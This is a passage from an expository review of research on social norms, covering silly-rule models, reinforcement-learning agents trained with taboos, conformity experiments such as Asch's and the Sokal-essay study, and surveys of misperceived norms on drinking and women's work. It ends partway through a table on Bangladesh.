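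Silly rules can drive members away when signalling reduces their payoffs enough. Suppose R = 1 and 60 per cent of members are punishers. The victim in an important interaction can expect 0.2, and each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to him on average. At a density of 0.95, there are 20 interactions for every important one. If a punisher loses c = 0.02 by signalling in each interaction, he loses 0.4 for each 0.1 he gains, and he would do better to leave. Without silly rules he would lose only 0.02. When punishers leave, the members who stay have less protection.

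Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members in three situations, with 1,000 groups for each combination of density and cost in the first.

| Situation | Actual share of punishers | Starting belief (punishers : non-punishers) | Effect of a higher density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members are confident in enforcement | 0.6 | 30 : 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling costs rise |
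| Members lose confidence without cause | 0.6 | 1.2 : 0.8 | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| Enforcement really has declined | 0.4 | 1.2 : 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

All members start with an estimate that 0.6 of the group are punishers, but their confidence in it differs. If a confident member meets one non-punisher, his estimate falls to 30/51, or about 0.59. The same encounter lowers a shaken member's estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4, which is low enough to make membership seem not worthwhile. If the group has only important rules, he must risk further losses to learn more, whereas many low-stakes silly rules let him stay and watch at little risk. After a groundless loss of confidence, about 75 per cent of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or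 lost most of their members before stabilising.

When only 40 per cent of members are punishers, the group is no longer worth belonging to, so it is better for the group to collapse quickly. Members of high-density groups discovered the decline sooner and left after a few time steps.

The benefit depends on some strong assumptions. Every punisher in the model enforces silly and important rules alike. If the colleagues who care most about ties would ignore a theft, the new employee would misjudge his safety. The signals are also always honest. *Strong reciprocity*, a set of lecture notes on punishment models, describes a related case in which liars can replace non-punishers when the loss from signalling is small enough. Silly rules are most useful in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model when that loss is small, which may also be when false signals are most tempting.

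Real groups can have hundreds of rules. Singh cites a 1960 study of Malagasy taboos that identified more than 600 prohibitions and prescriptions, including 94 about animals and 57 about pregnancy and birth. The total does not show how many of these rules were silly in the technical sense, or how burdensome they were to enforce.

### Learning to punish

Silly rules might also help a group by giving its members practice at enforcement. To test this, Köster and colleagues trained artificial agents to gather berries in a simulated world. Each agent was a neural network that started by acting at random and learned by trial and error to earn more reward. Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them took part in each 1,000-step episode.

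Berries came in 24 colours, one of them poisonous, and were worth 4 points each. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate became worth only 1 point each. By then it might have eaten many other berries, so it had trouble learning which one had caused the harm.

Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another. If an agent had eaten a taboo berry, the others saw it in a different colour, but it could not see this mark itself. An agent that hit an unmarked target lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. An agent that hit a marked target gained a net 15 points, while the target lost 35 and its mark disappeared, so the group still lost 20 points in total.

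Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, or taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Only the populations with a taboo learned to avoid the poison, because punishment came long before the poison took effect. After the initial learning, they also earned more in total than populations without a taboo, even with the losses from punishment included.

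For part of the training, populations with the extra, pointless taboo earned the most reward. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods, and in three near the middle, these populations earned significantly more than those with only the useful taboo. Two of the differences remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage in total reward was temporary, but populations with both taboos avoided the poison better throughout. The preprint also reports that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, whereas those with both taboos did not.

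Köster and colleagues explain the gain by the order in which agents learned. The agents first became better at punishing, and once punishment was reliable they learned to avoid taboo berries. An agent has to recognise each taboo berry separately to comply, but it punishes every violator in the same way. With two taboos there were more violations early on, which gave agents more chances to practise punishing.

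If this is right, populations that punished more early on should have spent less time poisoned later. This held among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, where the correlation was −0.79. Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The comparison between the two conditions still fits the explanation, since populations with both taboos punished more early on and were poisoned less later.

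The preprint also varied the number of agents, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The pointless taboo tended to help more when extra colours or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. The pattern was uneven, though, and the benefit was greatest with eight agents, not with the largest number tested.

Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves and gave agents a large reward for punishing violators, so these experiments do not explain where pointless taboos come from. They acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would evolve, or that human societies have silly rules because of these benefits.

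### Avoiding the harmless berry when alone

Köster and colleagues also placed trained agents in an empty room with a single object and timed how quickly they approached it, a measure the paper compares to a revealed preference. Agents from populations with both taboos had learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry, and did so even here, with no other agent present to punish them. The researchers' reward function gave this berry 4 points, the same as any other harmless berry, so an observer who took the measure literally would be wrong to conclude that the agents disliked it.

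The agents had learned to avoid the berry in a world where eating it led to punishment, and they were not learning during the test. If they had been, they might have found that they could eat it safely in the empty room. The result complicates a natural test of endorsement. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm for its own sake from those who follow it for some further end, and suggests measuring the difference by how much their compliance depends on external rewards. By that measure, an agent that avoids the berry when alone might seem to value the taboo for its own sake, even though it learned to avoid the berry only because of punishment.

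### Which rules a machine can afford to break

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that did not distinguish important rules from silly ones could make two errors. It might assume that both are equally likely to vary between places, although silly rules such as dress codes can change for any reason or none. It might also treat every rule it sees enforced as equally important to people. That would do little harm while the system could follow them all. When it could not, they argue, it should prioritise important rules and compromise on silly ones.

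This advice is harder to apply than it sounds. If the system were short of time while making arrows for the Awá, it would stop smoking the feathers before it did anything that made the arrows less accurate. But the Awá may care more about the feathers than about a small loss of accuracy, especially since they shoot most of their game with a shotgun. The distinction between silly and important rules depends on material effects, so it doesn't show how much a rule matters to the people who follow it.

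Dropping a silly rule may also harm a group indirectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether people would have fewer chances to see if others enforce rules when many machines, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, ignore the silly ones. If so, a machine could weaken a group by breaking a rule that benefits nobody directly, even if it never broke an important one.

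## Laboratory experiments on conformity and costly rule-following

In the models, people comply with norms they oppose because the modellers gave them a reason to. It is hard to tell whether real people in an office do the same, because nobody knows for certain who likes ties. In a laboratory, an experimenter can ask a question with an obvious answer, or pay participants so that she knows which choice earns them most. If they then choose something else, she knows they had some other motive.

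### Asch's lines

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a reference line in length. Each student sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone answered aloud, with the student second to last. In some rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) gives the error rate of Asch's 123 students in those rounds as 36.8 per cent. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) cites an earlier report by Asch, in which the rate was 32 per cent and 74 per cent of the students answered wrongly at least once. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

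The answers people gave alone show that the lines were easy to judge, so the group must have caused the errors. But they don't show that every student who gave a wrong answer knew it was wrong, since hearing several others disagree may have made some students doubt their eyes. To find out, Asch would have had to ask the same students again in private after the group had spoken. About two-thirds of the answers given under group pressure were still right.

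Asch's conformity effect has held up well. Franzen and Mader cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 per cent. They ran their own replication in 2021 with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern, and analysed the answers of 202. Five confederates gave wrong answers in six of the ten rounds. Participants followed them 33 per cent of the time, ranging from 10 to 47 per cent depending on the lines being compared.

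A second group in Bern received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs everyone got for taking part. Their error rate was 25 per cent. Anyone in this group who knowingly gave a wrong answer gave up a franc to avoid standing out among strangers.

Franzen and Mader review earlier experiments with payment, which produced contradictory results. In one with 90 participants, a reward for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another, conformity disappeared among people paid for their own answers, but there were only ten of them. In a third, 391 people answered trivia questions online, and higher pay made them more likely to choose the most popular answer. These results make sense if people conform for two reasons. They conform to fit in when the answer is obvious, and payment gives them a reason to trust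 their own judgment instead. But the majority's answer is useful evidence when the answer isn't obvious, so payment gives them more reason to use it.

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The confederates again answered aloud, giving randomly assigned answers. 72 per cent of participants said that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

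Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and compare it with the rate for lines, but the two figures measure different things. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so the 38 per cent combines the people whom one group pulled towards "yes" with those whom the other pulled towards "no". The experiment also does not show whether participants changed their minds or only their answers. A system that took their answers as their opinions would have concluded that students in Bern strongly favoured or strongly opposed trade unions, depending on how the people before them had answered.

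### Criticising a dissenter in public

Asch's students had to state a judgement, but they did not have to criticise anyone who disagreed. In Centola, Willer and Macy's simulation, an unpopular norm spreads because people who have given in then press others to follow it. Willer and colleagues tested whether real people do this.

In their first study, 52 undergraduates each believed that they were tasting wine with five other students, but the others' responses came from a computer. To make participants anxious about their taste, the researchers told everyone that a test of art appreciation had qualified them for the group, invented a centuries-old Dutch tasting tradition, and gave the other tasters impressive backgrounds.

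Each participant tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine mixed with vinegar. Four simulated tasters rated the wines first. They praised A, gave B mostly Ds, and gave cup C a grade of C. The participant rated the wines next, and then a lone dissenter gave A and B the same top grade. Seventeen people who tasted the wines outside the group had rated A and B about equally, and both well above C.

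A computer crash destroyed one participant's data. Of the other 51 participants, 27 rated B below A, and three of these also rated it below the wine with vinegar. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability. Half believed the group would see their grades, and the other half believed the grades were anonymous.

Participants who had gone along with the group graded the dissenter below the others in public but above them in private. Participants who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both conditions. The more a participant had conformed, the more he favoured the conformists over the dissenter, and this link was significantly stronger in public (p < 0.03).

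This is false enforcement, but the groups were small. If the 27 split evenly, only 13 or 14 conformists graded in public. Some of them may also have honestly tasted a difference, since 11 participants rated B above A, against the group's opinion.

In the second, larger study, 76 undergraduates read an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The researchers attributed it to an invented Harvard professor of philosophy. Sixteen participants graded it in private, and their average was 1.56 on a scale where a C is 2 and a D is 1. The other 60 graded it in front of the group, after four simulated readers had praised it, and their average was 2.73, close to a B. This difference is much better evidence of insincerity than the wine ratings, because it is large (p < 0.001) and the researchers measured private opinion within the same experiment.

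A sixth, simulated reader then criticised the essay, and the 60 participants graded the other readers. As in the first study, participants who had praised the essay rated the critic below the other readers who praised it when grading publicly, but they rated both about equally in private. The link between conforming and favouring conformists was again significantly stronger in public (p = 0.01). But this time the conformists did not prefer the critic in private, so the result is weaker evidence that they were enforcing a view they rejected.

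Willer and colleagues explain this behaviour as an attempt to look sincere. A simpler possibility is that participants in the public condition were trying to earn good marks from the majority, since they graded first and expected the others to grade them too. Either motive would lead people to criticise in public someone they would not criticise in private.

Participants in the experiments, unlike agents in the simulation, gave up nothing by criticising others. Willer and colleagues expect that people would criticise less if they had to give something up. In a pilot study with 18 participants, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar and condemned an untainted one, but participants still rated the untainted wine higher. Willer and colleagues suggest that, unless the pressure is intense, people falsely enforce a judgement only if they are somewhat unsure about it.

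The third study tested whether criticising others makes a person look sincere. Another 45 undergraduates read the Sokal essay and then read about an earlier participant who had praised it in a group discussion. In one version, he gave a fellow admirer 8 out of 10 for competence and a critic of the essay 3. In the other, he gave both 5. The undergraduates then guessed what he had written about the essay in an anonymous questionnaire he completed before the discussion.

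They guessed an average score of 7.73 out of 10 if he had marked the critic down and 6.31 if he had not (p = 0.002). They were also less likely to suspect him of pretending if he had marked the critic down. Their own opinion of the essay made no difference, so even those who thought it was nonsense did not assume he did too.

Their inference would often be right in ordinary life. Willer and colleagues point out that most people who enforce norms presumably believe in them, and that unpopular norms benefit from this association. A machine that learned people's values by watching whom they criticise would make the same inference and be wrong in the same cases.

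### Waiting at a red light

In these experiments, the pressure came from other people. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo studied rule-following without that pressure. In their task, described earlier, participants moved a circle to a finishing line, and the rule was to wait for a traffic light to turn green, which took 12 seconds. Each participant had 20 units of money, worth one US dollar in total, and lost one unit per second until the circle crossed the line.

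Gächter and colleagues designed their experiments around four motives for conforming to a rule. In their CRISP framework, conformity (C) depends on intrinsic respect for rules (R); extrinsic incentives (I), such as fines; social expectations (S), meaning beliefs about what others do or approve of; and social preferences (P), meaning concern for how a breach would affect others. In the basic task, the only reasons to wait are respect for the rule and social expectations.

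The four sets of experiments had 14,034 participants, most of them American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the basic task, 70 per cent waited at the traffic light. When participants first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them, 58 per cent waited, so some of those who waited in the basic task may not have noticed that it cost them money. In a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60 per cent waited. On average, participants gave up 48 per cent of what they could have earned.

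To separate respect for the rule from social expectations, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants what they would do under different assumptions about other people. One group of 158 chose whether they would wait if almost nobody disapproved of breaking the rule, if almost everybody did, and at three levels in between. Another group of 159 made the same choice for five levels of compliance.

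| Response | Others' disapproval varies | Others' compliance varies |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 19% | 20% |
| Never wait | 29% | 34% |
| Wait once enough others disapprove or comply | 30% | 31% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

The people in the third row have the kind of thresholds that Granovetter and Kuran assumed in their models. Gächter and colleagues used these answers and the results of a later experiment to estimate that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule unconditionally and about 30 per cent follow it conditionally.

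A pointless rule was enough to create social expectations. Of 99 people who had not done the task, nearly 80 per cent said most others would see waiting as very appropriate, and 90 per cent said most others would see jumping the light as inappropriate. Another 95 people guessed what share of participants would wait, and their median guess of 60 per cent was close to the actual share.

In another experiment, participants repeated the task while watching up to six circles that replayed the movements of earlier participants. Without these peers, 77 per cent waited on the second attempt. Law-abiding peers hardly changed this figure, but a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered it by about eight percentage points. When all six peers jumped the light, 55 per cent of participants still waited, although only 28.5 per cent of these participants said, when asked hypothetically, that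 they would wait if hardly anyone else did.

The last experiment added reasons to comply one at a time. At first, jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then it also carried a 10 per cent risk of losing all the money, and finally that risk rose to 90 per cent. Separate groups again said what they would do under different assumptions about other people.

| Consequences of jumping the light | Complied | Would comply whatever others did or thought |
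|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| Charity loses a donation | 61% | 39% |
| Same, with a 10% risk of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| Same, with a 90% risk of punishment | 78% | 57% |

More than half of the participants complied before the researchers added any of these consequences. Only near-certain punishment raised compliance by much, and even then 22 per cent broke the rule. In the first row of the last column, people who always comply have no fine to fear and no charity to protect, so Gächter and colleagues treat their share as a measure of intrinsic respect for the rule. In the last row, however, many of those who always comply may simply want to keep their money.

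Even in the first row, respecting a rule is different from endorsing it. The researchers asked participants what most people would find appropriate, and deliberately did not ask for their own opinion. The experiments show that many people will pay to follow an arbitrary rule when alone, but not how many of them privately oppose it.

### Norms that leave the group worse off

Waiting for the light cost each participant money but harmed nobody else. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would enforce behaviour that makes their whole group poorer. Boyd and Richerson had argued on theoretical grounds that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour.

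In each round of the game, four players received 30 units each and could put up to 20 of them into a common account. Every unit in the account paid 0.2 units to each player. A contributor therefore lost 0.8 units for every unit put in, while the other three players gained 0.2 each, so the group lost 0.2 in total. If everyone contributed 20, each player ended the round with 26 units instead of 30. In some groups, players could also spend one unit to take three away from another player.

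Over 20 rounds, players contributed an average of 3.4 units per round in groups that could punish and 0.7 in groups that could not. In a second version, where contributions neither helped nor harmed the group as a whole, the averages were 5.6 in groups that could punish and 1.6 in groups that could not. Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once. Players who contributed less than the average of their co-players received more than three times as much punishment as those who contributed more.

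The punishers might have been trying to extort money instead of enforcing a norm. To check, Abbink and colleagues showed the instructions of the harmful game to 115 other people, some of whom also saw how a real group had played. They asked how appropriate each level of contribution was and paid a bonus for giving the most common answer, so people had a reason to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although contributing nothing was best for the group. Among the 30 people who saw a game with punishment, those who saw more punishment gave harsher ratings to contributing nothing. Groups that punished more may have differed in other ways, so the punishment did not necessarily cause the harsher ratings.

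This is evidence of a harmful norm, but not of an unpopular one. Players may have privately approved of contributing because it looks generous, or because taking from an account without paying into it seems unfair. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reliably distinguish a social norm from a personal moral commitment. They compare these contributions with the exchange of Christmas presents, which can also be both generous and wasteful.

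*Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* uses the same example to question whether such norms are as harmful as they look. It treats following a wasteful norm as a possible investment in social relations, which may lead to trust later. An experiment that ends with the game would measure the waste but not this later benefit.

Other experiments study how people escape a norm that harms them. One view is that people who each gain by matching the others will keep following a bad norm even if they know everyone would prefer another. The other is that the norm depends on pluralistic ignorance. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *Everybody's doing it*, tested these views against each other and found clear support for pluralistic ignorance. They also found that the strength of social interactions affected whether a bad norm persisted.

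Knowing that others want change may not be enough if someone has to go first. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that people who move early often suffer for it, even when everyone has reason to move. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015) found that groups were less likely to abandon an unpopular norm when there was a delay between people's support for a new norm and the change itself, or when the change required more supporters. Talking helped participants choose better norms, but did not necessarily lead to change when they were very unsure whether it would ever come.

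Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, tested whether a threshold model can predict when a group will abandon a harmful norm. Participants' preferences gradually shifted away from the norm, but anyone who broke it faced a penalty for differing from the others. The model correctly predicted whether groups would abandon the norm in 96 per cent of cases. Many groups kept the harmful norm even when participants could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Measures that gave participants a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups to switch.

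This is a much stricter test than Kuran could make with the revolutions of 1989, because the researchers knew people's incentives in advance. But the model's predictions were also more likely to hold, because the researchers had built the game around the trade-off it describes. The result shows that people respond to such incentives roughly as the model predicts, but not that people living under a real norm face similar incentives.

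### What payment reveals about preferences

The experimenters used two methods to find out what participants would choose without the norm. Asch, and Willer and colleagues, had people give their judgements in private. Gächter and colleagues, Abbink and colleagues, and Andreoni and colleagues attached money to each choice, a technique economists call inducing payoffs.

With induced payoffs, the experimenter knows what following a norm costs each player, which nobody knows in the field. A researcher studying a real dress code does not know how much each man would pay to leave his tie at home, whereas Abbink and colleagues knew that contributing ten units cost a player eight. But people also want things other than money, so the payoffs do not show whether a player who gives up eight units is complying with a norm or enjoys being generous. Private judgements can reflect everything a person cares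 about, but in the experiments on lines and on the Sokal essay they came from people other than those who faced the pressure. They therefore show how a group would have answered without pressure, but not what any one conformist privately thought.

The stakes were also low. Jumping the light could save a participant less than a dollar. In Abbink and colleagues' harmful game, the extra contributions in groups that could punish cost each player 10.8 units over the whole game, or about 43 Australian cents, excluding the cost of punishment. Franzen and Mader say that larger rewards might reduce conformity further or eliminate it. But social pressure was also weak, because participants were strangers with little reason to expect to meet again. Willer and colleagues suspect that false enforcement would be stronger in religious, military or professional groups whose approval people depend on. Since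 low stakes and weak social pressure could bias the results in opposite directions, it is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate how often people outside the laboratory comply with norms they oppose.

### Obedience to the experimenter

Participants may follow a rule simply because they think the experimenter wants them to. This objection is weak for Asch's experiment, where the experimenter asked for the correct answer, so obedient students should have ignored the group. It applies most directly to the work of Gächter and colleagues, whose instructions told participants what the rule was.

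They reply that they set out to study this kind of obedience, because a rule is by nature a demand on people. They also checked whether online workers had waited because they feared the researchers would not approve their work. Among 103 students who did the task in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham, 60 per cent waited, about the same share as online. However, the students were less anonymous, since the experimenter knew who they were.

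Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021), in *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, tried to separate obedience from learning a norm. In their study, 369 participants repeatedly divided points between themselves and a stranger. Halfway through, most participants predicted choices that were extremely generous or, if they had been spiteful themselves, extremely spiteful. Some predicted the choices of an earlier participant, some those of the majority of a group, and some those of a computer with a fixed criterion. People who drift towards a computer's choices are probably not learning what other people approve of, but they may think that the experimenter expects them to change.

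Panizza and colleagues concluded that most participants conformed either because they presumed the authority wanted them to or because they had learned that other people followed the norm closely. Some of those who waited at the red light may therefore have been deferring to the researchers.

How much this matters depends on the norm. When a manager issues a dress code, people wear ties partly out of deference to authority, so an experiment that removed this deference would leave out part of the explanation. Many norms have no author, and Gächter and colleagues leave it to future research whether people follow such norms as readily as a rule that an experimenter states.

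## Surveys and field studies comparing private opinion with public conduct

When an experimenter asks a student to compare the lengths of three lines, the experimenter already knows the right answer. Outside the laboratory, researchers do not know in advance what a town thinks of heavy drinking, or of married women taking jobs, so they have to ask people. But someone who hides an opinion from his neighbours may also hide it from a stranger with a questionnaire.

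### How researchers measure private opinion

Researchers usually have participants answer anonymously, in writing or on a phone. They then ask each participant to guess how the others answered, often with a prize for the closest guess. If 80 per cent of a group support something and the average guess is 50 per cent, the group underestimates its own support by 30 percentage points.

Anonymity helps only if participants believe in it. A list experiment protects them further because they never state their sensitive opinion directly. Suppose a manager wants to know how many of her 200 workers dislike wearing ties. She divides them at random into two groups of 100. The first group reads three statements, about the coffee, the car park and the opening hours, and each worker reports only how many he agrees with. The second group does the same with a list that adds "I would rather not wear a tie".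 Workers in the first group agree with 1.5 statements on average, and those in the second with 2.2. The lists differ only in the tie statement, so the difference of 0.7 means that about 70 per cent of the workers dislike ties.

A worker in the second group who reports "2" doesn't reveal whether he dislikes ties. He does reveal it if he reports "4", which means he dislikes them, or "0", which means he doesn't mind them, so the other three statements should be ones that few people would entirely accept or entirely reject as a set. The method also assumes that the extra statement does not change how people count the other three.

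Its main drawback is imprecision, because opinions about coffee and parking add noise. If the workers' counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 for a direct question to all 200. The manager also learns only what percentage of the men dislike ties, not which ones.

### Drinking on campus

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton University students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with alcohol and how comfortable the average Princeton student was. Students rated their own comfort at 5.3 on average and the average student's at just above 7, according to Nautilus' *This Psychological Concept Could Be Shaping the Presidential Election*. If the sample was representative and the answers were honest, the two numbers should have been about the same.

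This is good evidence of a shared misperception but weaker evidence of an unpopular norm. The midpoint of the scale is 6, so the average student was close to neutral. Some students may have disliked the drinking around them while others enjoyed it, and an average cannot show how many drinkers privately objected.

Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. Men's attitudes to drinking moved towards what they believed the norm to be, while women's did not. Students who felt out of step with the norm tended to feel more alienated from the campus, although their views were not unusual. If the men came to like drinking because they thought everyone else did, a survey at the end of the semester would have recorded sincere opinions that came from a mistaken belief about other students.

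The answers may not have been honest, however. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a survey in which 21.1 per cent of students reported drinking 10 to 29 times in the previous month, yet students believed that more than half of their peers drank that often. If students under-report their own drinking, as the site says they may, their guesses about others could be more accurate than the survey suggests.

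If students drink partly because they overestimate how much others drink or approve of drinking, correcting the mistake should make them drink less. Social-norms campaigns therefore used posters and leaflets to tell students the real figures. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002) reports substantial positive effects in several pilot studies and campus experiments. In Schroeder and Prentice's (1998) experiment, new students who discussed how they and their peers misjudged one another's attitudes later reported drinking less than those who discussed how individuals make decisions about drinking.

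Larger evaluations showed little or no benefit. Wechsler and colleagues (2003) compared 37 American colleges that had run such campaigns with 61 that had not, and found no fall in drinking at the colleges with campaigns. In a 2015 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Foxcroft and colleagues examined 70 studies of giving students information about norms and concluded that any benefits were too small to matter in practice.

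These results do not show that students already knew the truth, because a poster may also fail if students ignore it or don't believe it. Some evaluations never checked whether students' beliefs had changed. Ross and Wang cite a 2018 study which found that binge drinking had gradually declined along with students' estimates of how common it was, though the estimates were still wrong. But a campaign can correct beliefs without changing drinking much, because many students drink for reasons unrelated to the norm, such as enjoyment.

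### Saudi men and women's work outside the home

A norm that keeps women at home is easier to study than a norm about drinking, because researchers can offer people a specific way to break it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives took a job. In a 2018 national survey of young married men, only 4 per cent said their wives worked outside the home.

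The main experiment took place in a Riyadh hotel in October 2017. Five hundred married men aged 18 to 35 took part in sessions of about 30. The men in each session lived in the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. They answered on their own phones, and every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen. The survey company had the men's names but not their answers, while the researchers had the answers but only the last three digits of each man's phone number.

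In these conditions, 87 per cent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that 63 per cent of the others in the room would agree, even though the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men how many in their session had agreed. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her advertisements for jobs outside the home. Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

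| Outcome | Men who did not see the result | Men who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in employment. The effect on sign-ups came from the men who had underestimated support, of whom 21.4 per cent signed up without the correction and 33.5 per cent with it. The correction made no significant difference among the rest. This is what one would expect if the men had been holding back for fear of disapproval, although the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

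The later results are based on few people. The company reached 381 men whose answers the researchers could match, and the interview figures represent two wives in one group and 11 in the other. Husbands also supplied the information, and a man who had learned that his neighbours approved of working wives might have been more willing to report that his wife was looking for a job.

A second experiment avoided this problem. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work as interviewers, either by phone from home or face to face in a shopping mall for 20 per cent more pay. The company told some of them, chosen at random, that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women's right to work outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18 to about 33 per cent and, according to the company's records, the share who turned up for the job from 15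 to about 26 per cent.

Correcting a belief about other people therefore changed what people did. Someone inferring the women's preferences from their choices would have concluded different things about some of them before and after a message that contained no information about the job.

The message may have worked in ways other than removing a fear of disapproval. Men who learned that others supported women's work might have concluded that many firms wanted to hire women, but the correction barely changed their estimates of how many firms had workplaces suitable for both sexes. Some men may have changed their own opinions out of deference to the majority. Bursztyn and colleagues could not check this because they did not ask for the men's opinions again after the correction. Only 65 men had opposed women's work at the start, too few to show whether the correction affected them.

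Even among men who saw that their neighbours agreed with them, two-thirds preferred a $5 gift card to the job service. Many had a good reason, since 65 per cent of all the men said that their wives already had a job, usually one done from home. But a man can also believe that women should be allowed to work outside the home without wanting his own wife to do so. The 87 per cent figure measures support for allowing it. A machine that used that figure to estimate how many men wanted their own wives to work outside the home would overestimate the number, just as it would underestimate support for allowing it if it looked only at how few wives did.

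The researchers suspect that the misperception lasted because men seldom discussed the subject. In a survey of 703 married men in 2020, 59 per cent said that it rarely or very rarely came up among their male friends and relatives. The average underestimate of support was 40 percentage points among men who discussed it very rarely and 4 points among those who discussed it very often. The researchers acknowledge that the misperception could instead have caused the silence, because men who expect disapproval have a reason not to raise the subject.

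### How widespread the gaps are

Misperceptions of this kind also occur outside Saudi Arabia. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys of about 66,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked some people whether women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and others whether governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. Each person then guessed how many of 100 random men and how many of 100 random women in their country would agree.

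In every country, a majority supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. Average support across countries was 91.3 per cent, and the average guess was 20.6 points lower. In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80 per cent of men supported this freedom, but people thought most men opposed it. People also underestimated support for giving women priority in hiring in most countries, but overestimated it in 20, usually the more gender-equal ones. In Canada, people thought almost 70 per cent of women supported it, but most women did not.

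Some of this underestimation could arise without anyone hiding an opinion, because when almost everyone agrees with something, nearly every wrong guess is too low. People who are unsure might, for example, guess on average halfway between the true figure and 50 per cent.

| | Actual support | Halfway to 50% | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's freedom to work outside the home | 91.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
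| Priority for women in hiring leaders | 66.6% | 58.3% | 57.6% |
| Freedom to work, support among men | 88.2% | 69.1% | 59.6% |
| Freedom to work, support among women | 94.4% | 72.2% | 81.3% |

This rule reproduces the overall averages almost exactly, and it also predicts overestimates wherever the true figure is below half. But it fails for men and women separately, since people underestimate men's support by much more than the rule implies and women's by less. The researchers' explanation is that people give too much weight to whichever view is in the minority and exaggerate how far men and women differ. Neither of these tendencies requires men to conceal their opinions, so a gap between actual and perceived support is not by itself evidence of preference falsification.

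A false belief can still affect conduct, whatever its source. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023), a summary of the same project published by the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that both actual and perceived support go together with women's employment. This is only an association, and it could arise partly because people infer approval from seeing women at work.

Yang and Bursztyn (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, combined results from field studies on many other subjects, covering 434 measured perceptions and more than a million observations. They found that misperceptions were widespread, and much larger when people guessed about members of other groups. In an earlier version of the review, Bursztyn and Yang (2021) concluded that corrections generally change beliefs but change behaviour only sometimes, and often only immediately afterwards. The Saudi experiment is therefore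 a favourable case, since it had effects several months later.

People can also misjudge what others think about punishing those who break norms. In *Pluralistic ignorance of meta-norms*, Iwata and Shimizu (2025) report that people in Japan overestimate how appropriate others consider severe punishment. Statements on social media there sometimes attract very harsh responses, which may come from a small number of users. Centola and colleagues' simulated agents responded to the enforcement they saw around them, and real people may see an unrepresentative sample of enforcement.

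### When the followers of a norm approve of it

Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026), in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, looked for the same hidden support in rural north-west Bangladesh and did not find it. They questioned husbands and wives separately in 903 households. Nearly everyone thought the wife should take part in decisions about fish farming, and more than nine in ten approved of her earning money at home, but far fewer approved of her working elsewhere.

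| Activity | Wives who approved | Husbands who approved |
|---|---|---|
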